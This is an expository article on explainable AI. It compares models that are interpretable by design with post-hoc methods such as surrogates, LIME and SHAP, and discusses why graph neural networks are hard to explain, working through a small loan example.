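# Ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation of AI models, and why simple interpretable models struggle with graph data

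## Two ways to explain a model, and what a graph is

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can understand what trained machine-learning models do. A model is a function from inputs to predictions, and a learning algorithm sets its internal numbers, called parameters, from examples. Some models are small enough for a person to trace a prediction from start to finish, but many are too large. People who have to debug these larger models or answer for their decisions need another way to find out what a prediction was based on.

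An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be opaque because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of learned transformations, are mostly opaque for the first reason. Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* (2025), point out that these layers turn each input into a list of numbers with no readable meaning. Opacity also depends on the audience, since a model that its engineers can read may mean nothing to a patient or a borrower. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, therefore treat it as a spectrum.

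### A loan table, explained twice

Suppose a bank has to decide on four loan applications. The figures are invented, with money in thousands.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 52 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 31 | 4 | 0 |

An ante-hoc explanation comes from the design of the predictive model itself. The standard example is a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, with a branch for each outcome and a decision at the end of each path. A small tree for the bank might first refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, then refuse anyone else whose debt is above 20, and approve the rest. Applicant 3 has fewer than two missed payments but debt above 20, so the tree gives a refusal, and the path to that refusal is the explanation. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues,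 2018) notes that every path in a tree converts directly into an if-then rule. Applicant 3's path becomes "if missed payments are below two and debt is above 20, refuse."

A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the bank's score is 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2 × missed payments, and it approves scores above zero. Applicant 3 scores 5.2 − 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.2 and gets the loan. The tree refused the same person because it doesn't let income offset a failed debt test, as the linear rule does. Both models are easy to read. Guidotti and colleagues list trees, rules and linear models as the small set that the field recognises as interpretable.

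A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone applies to a model after training. Say the bank uses a neural network instead, and the network refuses applicant 3. Nobody can read the reason off its parameters. An analyst can still make many slightly altered copies of applicant 3's row, with a little more income or a little less debt, run the network on each copy, and fit a linear rule to the results. If debt gets a large negative weight, the analyst reports that debt counted heavily against this applicant. The linear rule is then a surrogate model: a simple model that imitates the outputs of an opaque one and that people read in its place. Liu, Feng and Hu, in *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, describe a shortcut for models with a usable gradient. Near the input $x^*$ the analyst can write

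$$f(x) \approx f(x^*) + w^\top (x - x^*),$$

where $f$ is the opaque model and each entry of $w$, taken from the gradient, gives the sensitivity of the output to one feature.

Some post-hoc methods, usually called model-agnostic, need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Others, called model-specific, use the model's internals. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on reasoning over explanations, also uses these terms.

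The analyst's linear rule is a local explanation because it explains one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The bank's small tree provides both, since the whole tree shows how every decision is made and a single path explains the decision for one applicant. Post-hoc methods can also aim for global explanations. For example, the analyst could run the network on every past application and fit one tree to all the predictions. This is much harder for a small model than local explanation, because a local surrogate only has to match the network for applicants similar to the one being explained. However, a local surrogate doesn't justify conclusions about the next applicant.

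### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model relied on. Its plausibility is how well it matches what people expect, whether or not the model works that way.

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe language systems that use a separate generator, trained on explanations written by people, to produce a reason for each decision. The reasons read well because the generator has learned to imitate human ones, but they may not match the decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation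 would warn them of an error, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Better performance by users is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Human judges' opinions are also poor evidence, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation.

Surrogates have a version of this problem. Researchers usually grade a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the opaque model, rather than by its accuracy, which compares predictions with true outcomes. But a surrogate can agree with a model while using different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and its readers would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees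 such a prediction with its explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

Ante-hoc explanations also need to be verified, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that requires evidence. Researchers had taken attention weights, the scores some networks use to weigh the parts of an input, as built-in explanations, but later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

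### Where the line blurs

Suppose the analyst's global tree imitates the bank's network well. This kind of imitation is called distillation. If the network keeps making the decisions and the bank consults the tree for reasons, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be unfaithful. The same tree becomes an ante-hoc model if the bank retires the network and lets the tree decide, because its paths are then the actual grounds of each decision. Liu and colleagues classify distillation as interpretable modelling for this reason, and add that a simple model trained by imitation tends to perform better than one trained in the normal way. Rudin similarly argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the bank could discard the original.

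Size can also make a model hard to understand. People can inspect every step in a tree with thousands of leaves, but no one can hold the whole tree in mind. Sokol and Vogt point out that an algorithm can extract a few relevant rules from such a tree after training, and that these rules will describe the tree accurately because they come directly from its structure. A counterfactual, which states what change would have altered the outcome, can be accurate in the same way. "With a debt of 19, applicant 3 would have got the loan" is correct for the small tree above, however the analyst found it. But a linear rule with only a few weights can be useless as an explanation if its inputs are unreadable numbers produced by a network.

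Sokol and Vogt conclude that the families differ in whether the explanation gets its information from the predicting model itself or from a stand-in. That seems the right distinction, and it is fairly simple to apply in practice by checking which model makes the decisions and whether the explanation comes from that model.

### Graphs

The loan table describes each applicant separately. Suppose some applicants have guaranteed each other's loans: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. Those ties may well affect who repays, but the table has no column for them.

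A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, where both nodes and edges may carry features. Here, the applicants are nodes and the guarantees between them are edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a road network, they are intersections and roads. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) lists deployed systems that learn from graphs, including travel-time estimates in Google Maps and product recommendations at Amazon.

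Software usually stores the edges in an adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 in row $u$ and column $v$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and a 0 otherwise. The node features go into a second matrix $X$, with one row per node. For the four applicants, whose pattern of ties is the example graph in a tutorial from PyTorch Lightning, a software library, and with missed payments as the only feature,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&1\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\0\\1\\0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

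Nodes 2, 3 and 4 form a triangle. A small pattern of connected nodes like this is called a motif. Motifs often matter in practice, as with a ring of six atoms in chemistry.

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. Swapping the numbers of applicants 1 and 4 would reorder the rows of $X$ and the rows and columns of $A$ without changing anything about the loans. A model that makes one prediction for the whole graph should therefore be permutation invariant, meaning that renumbering the nodes leaves its output unchanged. In Veličković's notation this is $f(PX, PAP^\top) = f(X, A)$, where $P$ is any matrix that reorders the nodes. If the model makes a prediction for each node, renumbering the nodes should reorder the predictions in the same way.

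Graph learning has three common tasks. Node prediction assigns a value to each node, such as the function of each protein in a network of interacting proteins, or each applicant's risk of default. Edge prediction assigns a value to a pair of nodes, such as whether a known drug might treat a disease. Whole-graph prediction assigns one value to the entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

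### One round of message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on a graph, usually by having each node repeatedly combine information from its neighbours. This is message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put several earlier models into one general form, which fits on a line:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t)},\; \sum_{w \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_w^{(t)}, e_{vw}\big)\Big).$$

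Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the list of numbers attached to node $v$ after $t$ rounds, starting from the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and its neighbour $w$. The message function $M$ computes a contribution from each neighbour, the sum adds these contributions, and the update function $U$ merges the total with the node's own numbers. Training sets both functions. Some GNNs use an average or a maximum instead of the sum, which works because none of the three depends on the order of the neighbours. For a whole-graph prediction, a final readout function combines all the nodes' numbers.

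In the simplest version, which can be worked out by hand, $M$ passes on each neighbour's value unchanged, and $U$ adds the sum of those values to the node's own value.

| Node | Start | Sum over neighbours | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 5 |

Applicant 4 has a clean record but has a value of 1 after the first round, which comes from applicant 3. Applicants 1 and 3 share no edge, but after a second round of the same step, applicant 3's value includes applicant 1's missed payments, passed on through applicant 2. In general, $L$ rounds gather information from nodes up to $L$ edges away, as *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also notes.

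The last column illustrates why GNNs are hard to explain. Nodes 1, 3 and 4 all end on 5, but for different reasons. Node 1 gets 4 from its own record and 1 from node 3. Node 3 gets 2 from node 1 and 3 from its own single missed payment, which has gone out to the neighbours and come back. Node 4 has no missed payments and gets all 5 from nodes 1 and 3. Arithmetic is enough to recover these shares in this toy case, but recovering them is harder in an actual GNN, which has long lists of numbers at each node and applies learned weights and nonlinear functions between rounds.

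GNNs also differ in how they fill in the formula. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 200 designs into one equation that separates where information moves from what moves. The sum in the table is the graph isomorphism network (GIN) without its learned parts. The basic version of GraphSAGE averages over neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message down according to how many edges the two nodes have, so the message from node 2 to node 3 would have a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \times 3}$, about 0.29.

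Liu and colleagues observe that a GNN's intermediate numbers are as unreadable as those of any deep network, and that the model does not show which paths mattered most for a prediction. They also give two reasons to expect GNNs to be easier to explain than other networks: nodes often stand for recognisable things, and information travels along visible links. Explanations of GNNs therefore usually select important nodes, edges or features.

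On graphs, researchers often test plausibility by checking whether an explanation selects a pattern they already know to be predictive. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for AMIGA, an ante-hoc model that adds up contributions from node features and motifs. AMIGA's explanations scored 0.99 and 1.00 on two synthetic datasets, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A good score is weaker evidence when the model is opaque, because the model might have reached the right labels using something other than the known pattern.

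### Four points of comparison

The choice between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation turns on four points, and graphs put pressure on each of them.

Expressiveness is the range of patterns that a model can represent. A model cannot learn a pattern that it cannot represent, however readable it is. The bank's tree, for example, has no test for "some guarantor has missed a payment", so it cannot learn that pattern. Faithfulness is a concern for both post-hoc and ante-hoc explanations. A surrogate can describe a GNN inaccurately, and according to Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, earlier work has found that some graph models with built-in explanations can be unfaithful too.

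The sources seem to disagree about accuracy. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for tables with meaningful features. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, working on graphs, find that opaque GNNs are still more accurate than AMIGA on most real-world benchmarks. The two approaches also differ in when they need computation. An ante-hoc model has to meet its constraints during training, but its explanations then take little extra computation. A post-hoc method leaves training unchanged but may have to run the opaque model many times to explain its prediction for a single applicant.

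## The case for building interpretability into the model

The best-known case for ante-hoc models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin limits it to high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, loans and medical treatment, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that always agreed with an opaque model would amount to the model itself, so nobody would need the original.
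2. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the model misreports it in those cases.
3. People who make high-stakes decisions cannot accept such misreports.
4. An equally accurate interpretable model often exists.
5. They should therefore use the interpretable model.

Rudin came to this view through work for Con Edison, New York's power company, on predicting which manholes would catch fire or explode. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she recalls showing the company a model that depended on the number of neutral cables. Its staff said this number didn't belong in the model, and they were right, because the database had a flaw. They could object because the model was small enough to read. Being able to check a model this way is a benefit that doesn't depend on the first two steps of the argument, and it would remain even if post-hoc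 explanations were much better.

### Does a separate explanation have to be wrong?

Whether the first step holds depends on what counts as an explanation. By "explanation," Rudin means a surrogate model, for which the step is nearly true by definition.

The argument may not apply to explanations that aren't meant to reproduce the whole model. A counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would change the output, can be exactly true of a neural network without being a copy of it. Rudin objects that counterfactuals leave too much out. An applicant might qualify for a loan by cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week, and the lender doesn't know which is easier for that person. She makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output but don't show how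 the network used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog.

For the second step, Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong in a tenth of cases. Anyone who can run both models can see when their outputs differ and discard the explanation. A surrogate that gives the same output as the model for a different reason, like the one that used race in Rudin's re-arrest example, is more dangerous because the error is much harder to notice. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.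 *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls such a surrogate a "how-possibly explanation", meaning that it gives one way the model might work. The second step is therefore stronger if it also covers surrogates that match the model's outputs but misrepresent how it reaches them.

### Can an inexact explanation still be useful?

Some philosophers argue that post-hoc explanations have value even though they are inexact. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) compares them to idealized scientific models, which help people understand a subject despite misrepresenting it. On this view, an explanation does not have to agree perfectly with the opaque model or compute in a similar way.

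Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, and asks which falsehoods are harmless. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the law distorts only what makes no difference. Sullivan contrasts this with a pollution model from the Dutch health institute, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. That simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods commonly fail the same test, because they distort things that do make a difference. A surrogate that substitutes race for age and criminal history would also fail, since it distorts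 what drove the prediction. Fleisher's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that inexact explanations are useless in principle, but it does little to defend current methods.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to measure how much of a model an explanation conveys. They built a new predictor by adding up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature, then tested it on unseen data. They fitted only a constant, so the predictor could not learn what the explanation had left out. On 13 real datasets, the opaque models averaged 0.917 on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor built from the best of four explanation methods scored 0.895. They conclude that their results lean against Rudin, since a user could keep the opaque model's accuracy and still learn most of what it does.

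However, their score compares predictions, and they acknowledge that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. They respond by proving that one of the four methods gives the best possible additive summary of a model when the features are independent. Features in real tables are almost never independent, but they estimate that typical correlations reduce the variance the summary explains by only 1–2%. Even an excellent summary of a model's average behaviour may be wrong about a particular applicant.

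Rudin sees some use for inexact explanations. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. An interpretable model "or even an explainable model", she writes, would have revealed the problem. To help find such a fault, an explanation only needs to identify something an engineer can check. Rudin proposes calling inexact explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", so that nobody mistakes them for the basis of a decision.

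### What high stakes add

The third step is strongest when someone has to act on the explanation. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, which judges must somehow factor in. A published list of inputs would reveal the omission. But to correct for it, a judge also needs to know how much each other factor contributed to the score, and a surrogate that misstates those contributions would lead to the wrong correction.

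Another of her arguments is about data-entry errors and has less to do with opacity. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) will contain at least one mistake. This is a good reason to prefer models with few inputs, but a fully transparent model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

People need an explanation less when they can check a model's output directly. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin accepts opaque models for outlining organs in medical scans, because a person can correct the outlines afterwards. She also accepts them for advertising and other uses where errors matter little.

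### Trees, scorecards and additive models

An interpretable model limits the form of its function so that people can follow it. The simplest forms use logical conditions, as decision trees do. A rule list is a tree with a single long branch, which a reader follows from the top until a condition holds. Rudin's standard example predicts re-arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
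- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from Florida data by looking for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the model gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1,000 training cases, an extra rule has to correct at least ten errors to be worth adding. Older tree algorithms choose one condition at a time without searching for the best overall combination, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Finding the best combination is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute by ruling out large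 groups of lists without examining them.

A scoring system is a linear rule with few features and whole-number weights, so people can add up the points by hand. The bank from the loan table could give 2 points for debt above 20 and 1 point for each missed payment, and refuse anyone with 2 points or more. Applicant 1 gets 2 points, applicant 3 gets 3, and the others get none. This scoring system makes the same decision as the bank's small tree for every possible applicant, and it also ranks applicants by risk. The main example in Rudin's *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, is 2HELPS2B, a score for critically ill patients. Neurologists award points for patterns in a recording of the patient's brain activity, and a table converts the total into a risk of seizure.

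People have drawn up scoring systems by hand since at least 1928, when one for predicting parole violations added points for being a "recent immigrant". The system was simple enough that readers could see at once what was objectionable about it. Learning a good scoring system from data is difficult because rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model tends to make it inaccurate. Rudin's RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches directly for the best whole-number weights, usually between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each feature the model includes.

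A linear rule forces each feature to have a constant effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses age to show why this is too restrictive: the risk of re-arrest should fall with age and then level off, and no straight line can do that. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

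Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and training determines the shape of each curve $f_j$. When the model predicts a probability, a fixed function converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To read a GAM, a person looks up the applicant's value on each curve and adds up the results. Each curve gives its feature's exact contribution to the total, and plotting all the curves shows the whole model. The bank's scorecard is a simple GAM in which the curve for debt is a single step.

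Each curve in a GAM depends on only one feature, so the model cannot represent that debt matters more when income is low unless its designer adds a term $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for that pair. A reader can still plot such a term as a surface, but ten features already have 45 possible pairs.

### Transparent models that are too large

Rudin argues that a transparent model can give short explanations even when the whole model is too large to take in, such as a tree with thousands of leaves. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever any one of several hundred conditions holds, and one of them is "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A client who meets that condition needs to see only that condition, because it is enough for refusal whatever else is in the file. The explanation is therefore short and faithful.

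This works for refusals, which Rudin assumes are the only decisions the bank has to justify. To explain an approval, the bank would have to show that none of the conditions applies. A refused client who fixes the stated problem may find that another condition still applies. An auditor who wants to know how the bank treats a particular group of applicants has to study the entire set. The reply therefore holds for local explanations but largely fails for the global one, which is why Rudin's optimisation methods penalise size.

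### Prototypes and concepts

Small trees and scorecards are little use for images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin and her colleagues instead built a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. They call the network ProtoPNet. During training it selects typical parts, or prototypes, for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and learns how to measure similarity. Given a new photograph, it finds the part that best matches each prototype and computes

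$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity to prototype $k$ and $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that prototype for class $c$. The class with the highest score wins. A reader sees the matched parts side by side, with their similarities and weights, and these are the numbers that the network actually added up. This gives more information than a saliency map because it shows what the network compared each part with. But the similarity itself comes from unreadable layers, so the reader can't tell whether two throats matched because of their colour, their texture or the lighting.

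A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of parts of examples. One network estimates a short list of concepts from the input, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a second model, usually a simple one, predicts the outcome from those estimates alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. People have to label both the concepts and the outcomes in the training data. A bank could use such a model to read applicants' letters, with "steady job" and "large existing debts" as concepts. The loan officer would see both estimates and how they led to the decision. If the officer knew one estimate was wrong, they could correct it and rerun the second model.

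The known weakness of this design is leakage, where the estimates carry information beyond the named concepts. Suppose the first network gives people with steady jobs a score of 0.95 if they live in a wealthy district and 0.85 if they don't, and the second model approves anyone above 0.9. The officer would read both scores as "has a steady job", but whether these people get the loan depends on their district. An officer who changed a 0.85 to 1 would turn a refusal into an approval without learning anything new about the job. Training both parts together encourages leakage because extra information in the scores can reduce the final error. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this form of leakage, but it would also hide real uncertainty about the concepts.

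Both designs therefore make only the last step of the computation readable. They are still ante-hoc, but their explanations are reliable only to the extent that the network detects what people take the prototype or concept to mean.

### Where the accuracy claim applies

Rudin qualifies the fourth step by saying that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features are naturally meaningful, as in a table of ages, debts and past offences. In her 2025 paper she adds that the outcomes should be noisy, meaning that two people with identical records may behave differently. Many different models then perform about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. She accepts that complex networks dominate in image recognition and language, but argues that prototype networks can match ordinary ones on images. She told AIhub that nobody yet knows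 how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

Even where an interpretable model can match an opaque one's accuracy, Rudin concedes that finding it takes more computation and more knowledge of the subject than training the opaque model, and that many organisations lack the staff. But she argues that in high-stakes work a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. Opaque models can also help with the search. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a summary of a keynote by Rudin, her team found that a widely used opaque model for predicting breast cancer relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. The team then built a much simpler model based on those differences that performed nearly as well.

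The fourth step is only that a suitable model *often* exists, so it supports requiring people to look for one before using an opaque model, but not banning opaque models completely. Rudin proposed a rule of this kind in her statement for the Senate. It would prohibit opaque models in decisions that deeply affect someone's life unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. In her earlier paper, she also suggests a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce opaque models would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

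Raw graphs don't meet the condition that features be meaningful. Because node numbers are arbitrary, the same entry of an adjacency matrix describes unrelated pairs of nodes in different graphs. An analyst could add a meaningful column, such as "number of guarantors with a missed payment", but would have to know before training which connections matter.

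## The case for explaining a model after training

An analyst who doesn't know in advance which connections in a graph matter can still train an opaque model on the raw data, test how well it predicts, and study it afterwards. The case for post-hoc explanation starts with a model that works but that nobody can interpret directly.

Fleisher describes post-hoc methods as tools for tasks where an interpretable model would be much less accurate. Many developers believe translation and image recognition are such tasks. Post-hoc methods do not change the original model, so an organisation gives up no accuracy to get an explanation. Many people who need explanations also had no part in building the model. A regulator examining a bank's model cannot redesign it, and neither can a hospital that has bought a diagnostic system. Rudin's advice to build something simpler is therefore useful mainly to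 developers and the people who write rules for them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a model-agnostic method can explain kinds of model that don't exist yet, and that developers can use it to compare any two candidate models on the same terms.

Finally, explaining a trained model may reveal patterns that experts have missed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Klein's team used post-hoc methods to identify the parts of the tissue images that their networks relied on. The best network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than on beta cells, the insulin producers central to the usual account of the disease. The explanations also suggested that fat cells lie closer to the patients' islets, the clusters of hormone-producing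 cells. The team then measured these distances and found a significant association after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

That finding would stand even if the explanation had misdescribed the network, because the measurement is the evidence for it. The study is therefore a good argument for using post-hoc explanations to generate hypotheses. Oh goes further, arguing that these explanations can provide justified scientific understanding if researchers acknowledge that they are approximate and test them against evidence. An explanation of a refused loan is hard to test in this way, because nobody makes a second measurement.

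### LIME: a linear model fitted around one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It is a precise version of what the bank's analyst did earlier with altered copies of applicant 3's row. The analyst first describes the input as a set of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a document or the patches of an image. LIME then creates random copies with some parts switched off, runs the opaque model $f$ on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Last, it fits a simple model $g$ that minimises

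$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

$x$ is the original input, $z$ is a copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the copy are on. $D$ is a distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar to $x$. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ simple. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear model with at most $K$ non-zero weights.

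Suppose the bank's network estimates a 70% risk of default for applicant 3. Switching a feature off replaces its value with that of a typical applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. Three features give only eight copies, so the analyst can use them all. The figures are again invented, and for simplicity a copy's weight halves with each feature switched off.

| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Network's risk (%) | Weight |
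|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 30 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| 40 | 30 | 1 | 80 | 1/2 |
| 52 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 1/2 |
| 52 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 1/4 |
| 52 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 1/8 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 21, adds 33 points for applicant 3's debt and 23 for the missed payment, and subtracts 10 for the income. The analyst would report that debt counted most heavily against this applicant. The total is about 68 rather than 70 because a linear model cannot represent how debt and missed payments reinforce each other in this network.

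Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on decision trees and linear models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. It recovered more than 90% of them. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

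A third experiment used a text classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, partly by relying on words such as "Posting" from message headers, but only 57% of ordinary websites about the two subjects. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored 89% on the posts and 69% on the websites. Anyone who went by accuracy on the posts would have chosen the worse classifier, but crowd workers with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better one from a few explanations. In both experiments, however, the fault was easy to recognise once it appeared in LIME's explanations. Users may do much worse with a spurious pattern that they don't already suspect.

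### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one contribution per feature. They proposed choosing the contributions with a formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. In their method, called SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The contribution of feature $i$ is

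$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ appears, and averaging that change over every possible order.

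The table above supplies all the values needed. With nothing known about the applicant, the risk is 30. Debt comes first in a third of the orders and raises the risk from 30 to 50. It comes last in another third and raises the risk from 30 to 70. In the remaining orders it follows either income or missed payments:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac13(50-30) + \tfrac16(40-20) + \tfrac16(80-40) + \tfrac13(70-30) = 30.$$

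The same calculation gives 20 for missed payments and −10 for income. Adding all three to the starting value of 30 gives exactly 70.

Lundberg and Lee call this exact match "local accuracy". They also require that a missing feature gets a contribution of zero. Their third requirement is that a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME can produce the same values with a different weighting. In the three-feature case, the six mixed copies get equal weight, and the fit must match the first and last rows exactly.

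SHAP values are unique, but they can still be misread. Debt alone adds 20 points to the risk and a missed payment alone adds 10, but together they add 50. SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally between them, and the result does not show that the two features interact. An applicant who reads "debt: +30" might expect the risk to fall by 30 points if the debt fell to 10, but according to the table it would fall by 40.

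The expected predictions are also hard to obtain. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, as a later section discusses. Lundberg and Lee therefore allow two shortcuts, treating the features as independent and filling in average values for the unknown ones, as in the table. The second is exact only when the model is linear, but people mostly use SHAP on nonlinear models.

### A tree fitted to the whole model

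The global surrogate tree described earlier is a small tree that the analyst trains on the network's decisions instead of the true outcomes. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 950 of 1,000 applications that the analyst kept out of training. This 95% agreement, called the tree's fidelity, is good evidence that the tree will usually predict the network's decisions for similar applicants.

A high average may hide poor agreement for some applicants. If 40 of the 50 disagreements fall in one leaf that holds 100 applicants, the tree agrees with the network for only 60% of them and for about 99% of everyone else. *ReasonX* therefore uses the fidelity at each leaf, so an applicant can see how far to trust the rule that covers them. The overall rate should also be compared with a baseline. If the network approves 95% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone will agree with it 95% of the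 time without explaining its decisions.

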